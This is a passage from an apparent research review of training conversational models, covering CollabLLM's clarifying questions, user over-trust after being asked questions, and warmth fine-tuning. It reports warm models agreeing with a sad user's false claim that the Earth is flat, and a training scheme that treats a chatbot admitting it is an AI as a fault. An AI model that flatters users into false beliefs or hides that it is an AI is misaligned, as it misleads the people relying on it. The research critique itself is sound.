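Here $S$ measures how well the final result meets the user's goal, $n$ is the number of tokens in the conversation, and $J$ is a language model's rating of how engaging the assistant was. The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty for length. The researchers used three continuations per reply, each up to two turns long, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer replies with higher rewards.

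One of their examples shows why a reward should account for later turns. A user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. The original Llama writes one immediately but also removes common words, which the user didn't want, and its final program is wrong. The trained model asks about the details first, then writes a correct program. A judge that rated only the first reply for helpfulness scored Llama's program higher. A test of correctness gave both first replies zero, because Llama's program was wrong and the trained model hadn't written one yet. The reward based on later turns was clearly higher for the question.

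The researchers tested the model on writing documents, programming and hard maths problems, again with a simulated user. They also tested the original Llama with an instruction to ask clarifying and follow-up questions. The table shows results for one of the four trained versions.

| Measure | Original Llama | Llama told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target document (0 to 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
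| Programs that passed their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct maths answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Tokens per maths conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |

Training the model did better than giving it an instruction on every measure, and conversations were shorter even though the model asked questions. But the gains were modest, and most of the programs and maths answers were still wrong. Ratings for interactivity also increased greatly, but this is weaker evidence because the training had rewarded a similar rating.

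A study with 201 people gives better evidence of a real benefit. Each participant wrote a document with one of the three assistants, without knowing which. Those who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than those who used the original Llama. One participant complained that the original model agreed with almost everything and there was "no discussion". But a participant who used CollabLLM said it asked for information they had already given.

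Wu and colleagues also tested whether the model could tell when to ask for clarification, using questions about short stories. The version of CollabLLM trained on programming asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the original Llama and 15.4% for GPT-4o. But it gave a direct answer to only 72.3% of the clear questions, compared with 90.4% for Llama and 95.6% for GPT-4o. If asking unnecessarily is as bad as failing to ask when needed, this version makes the right choice more often than Llama only when more than about a third of users' questions are ambiguous. A developer could therefore make an assistant ask more clarifying questions without making it better at judging when to ask them.

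### How users respond to being asked

A well-timed question can still make users check the answer less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, 180 people each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing and installing a smart lock. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation, and the other half received the recommendation directly. Two of every three recommendations broke one of the user's stated requirements. For example, one recommended lock would take two weeks to arrive, although the user needed it within a week.

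People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading a recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They also accepted more recommendations without changes, whether right or wrong.

| Recommendation | Accepted without questions | Accepted after questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61% | 76% |
| With an error | 39% | 52% |
| With an error in a part the assistant had asked about | – | 60% |
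| With an error in a part it hadn't asked about | – | 43% |

The last two rows suggest that most of the extra acceptance of faulty recommendations came from errors near the topics the assistant had asked about. For example, users were more likely to overlook the late delivery if the assistant had asked whether they would install the lock themselves and the recommendation respected their answer. When an error was in a part the assistant had asked about, 23% of users identified it in a request for changes, compared with 37% for errors elsewhere. Users who made no request were counted as not identifying the error.

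The questions also had benefits. People who answered them felt better understood, were more satisfied (5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.9), and made fewer requests for changes based on personal preference. Their general trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly from the other group's, so the questions seem to have reduced checking without raising overall trust.

The experiment can't show whether the questions themselves caused the effect, because the recommendations were also based on people's answers, and people may feel that a personalised recommendation needs less checking. The decisions also had no real consequences, and people might check more carefully before spending their own money. Still, *Is That Clear?* suggests that, as a sensible precaution, the assistant should check its own answer most carefully on the points it has asked about.

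### Warmth and accuracy

Training an assistant to be warmer can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer, aiming to keep the content the same. They fine-tuned five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

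The peer-reviewed version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), reports that the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user who feels down says the Earth is flat. The warm model offers sympathy and agrees, while the original model corrects the claim.

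This differs from the flattery that followed the GPT-4o update, because these models weren't rewarded for users' approval. They learned to agree from examples in which the researchers had meant to change only the style. As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with cold, direct replies. Those models were about as accurate as the originals or better, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the errors. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but this explained little of the gap in accuracy.

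It is less clear which part of warmth causes the harm. The warm style combined empathy, informal language and words like "we" with validating language, which is already close to agreement. In his reply to Ana, Ben is warm and informal but says he disagrees. Training a model on replies like his might not have the same effect, but Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test this.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes the idea that empathy itself makes models less factual and reliable. It compares three versions of the same training data, written in a neutral, warm or adaptive tone. It also tests eight standing instructions on 11 datasets. Four range from minimal to extreme warmth, and one reproduces the approach of Ibrahim and colleagues, which applies warmth everywhere. The other three limit warmth by reserving it for emotional content, putting correctness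 first, or warning against sycophancy. This is a fairer test of what a developer would want, because a good assistant can comfort somebody without agreeing with a false claim.

### Which methods researchers tested for harm

Most of this work measured either conversation or harm, but not both. OpenAI found that its filtered image model produced explicit and graphic content less often, but gave no figures on whether it became more common again after reweighting. Hasan and colleagues tested their models on emotional intelligence and found no consistent loss, but acknowledged that they didn't cover all safety-relevant behaviour.

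Wu and colleagues planned a safety assessment before releasing their models but report no test for harmful completions. Such a test is needed because their reward has no term for harm and measures success by the user's own goal. If a burglar wanted advice, asking about the type of lock could earn the model a high reward because the answer would improve its advice. A developer could subtract a penalty for harmful continuations, but would then have to check that the penalty didn't also discourage the model from asking harmless questions.

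Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue*, build a harm check into training for human-like private chat in Chinese. Before fine-tuning, they discard or repair any generated dialogue with a fatal fault, such as unsafe advice. Their best model passed a strict test of human-like behaviour in 39% of cases, compared with 32% for the best model without this training. These figures don't separate unsafe advice from other faults. They also count a chatbot's admission that it is an AI as a fatal fault, so the training discourages one kind of honesty as well as harm.

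Ibrahim and colleagues tested their warm models directly for harmful completions. The models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so the extra errors probably didn't come from weaker safety training. But they also gave more incorrect medical advice and supported more conspiracy theories, which a test of refusals alone would have missed.
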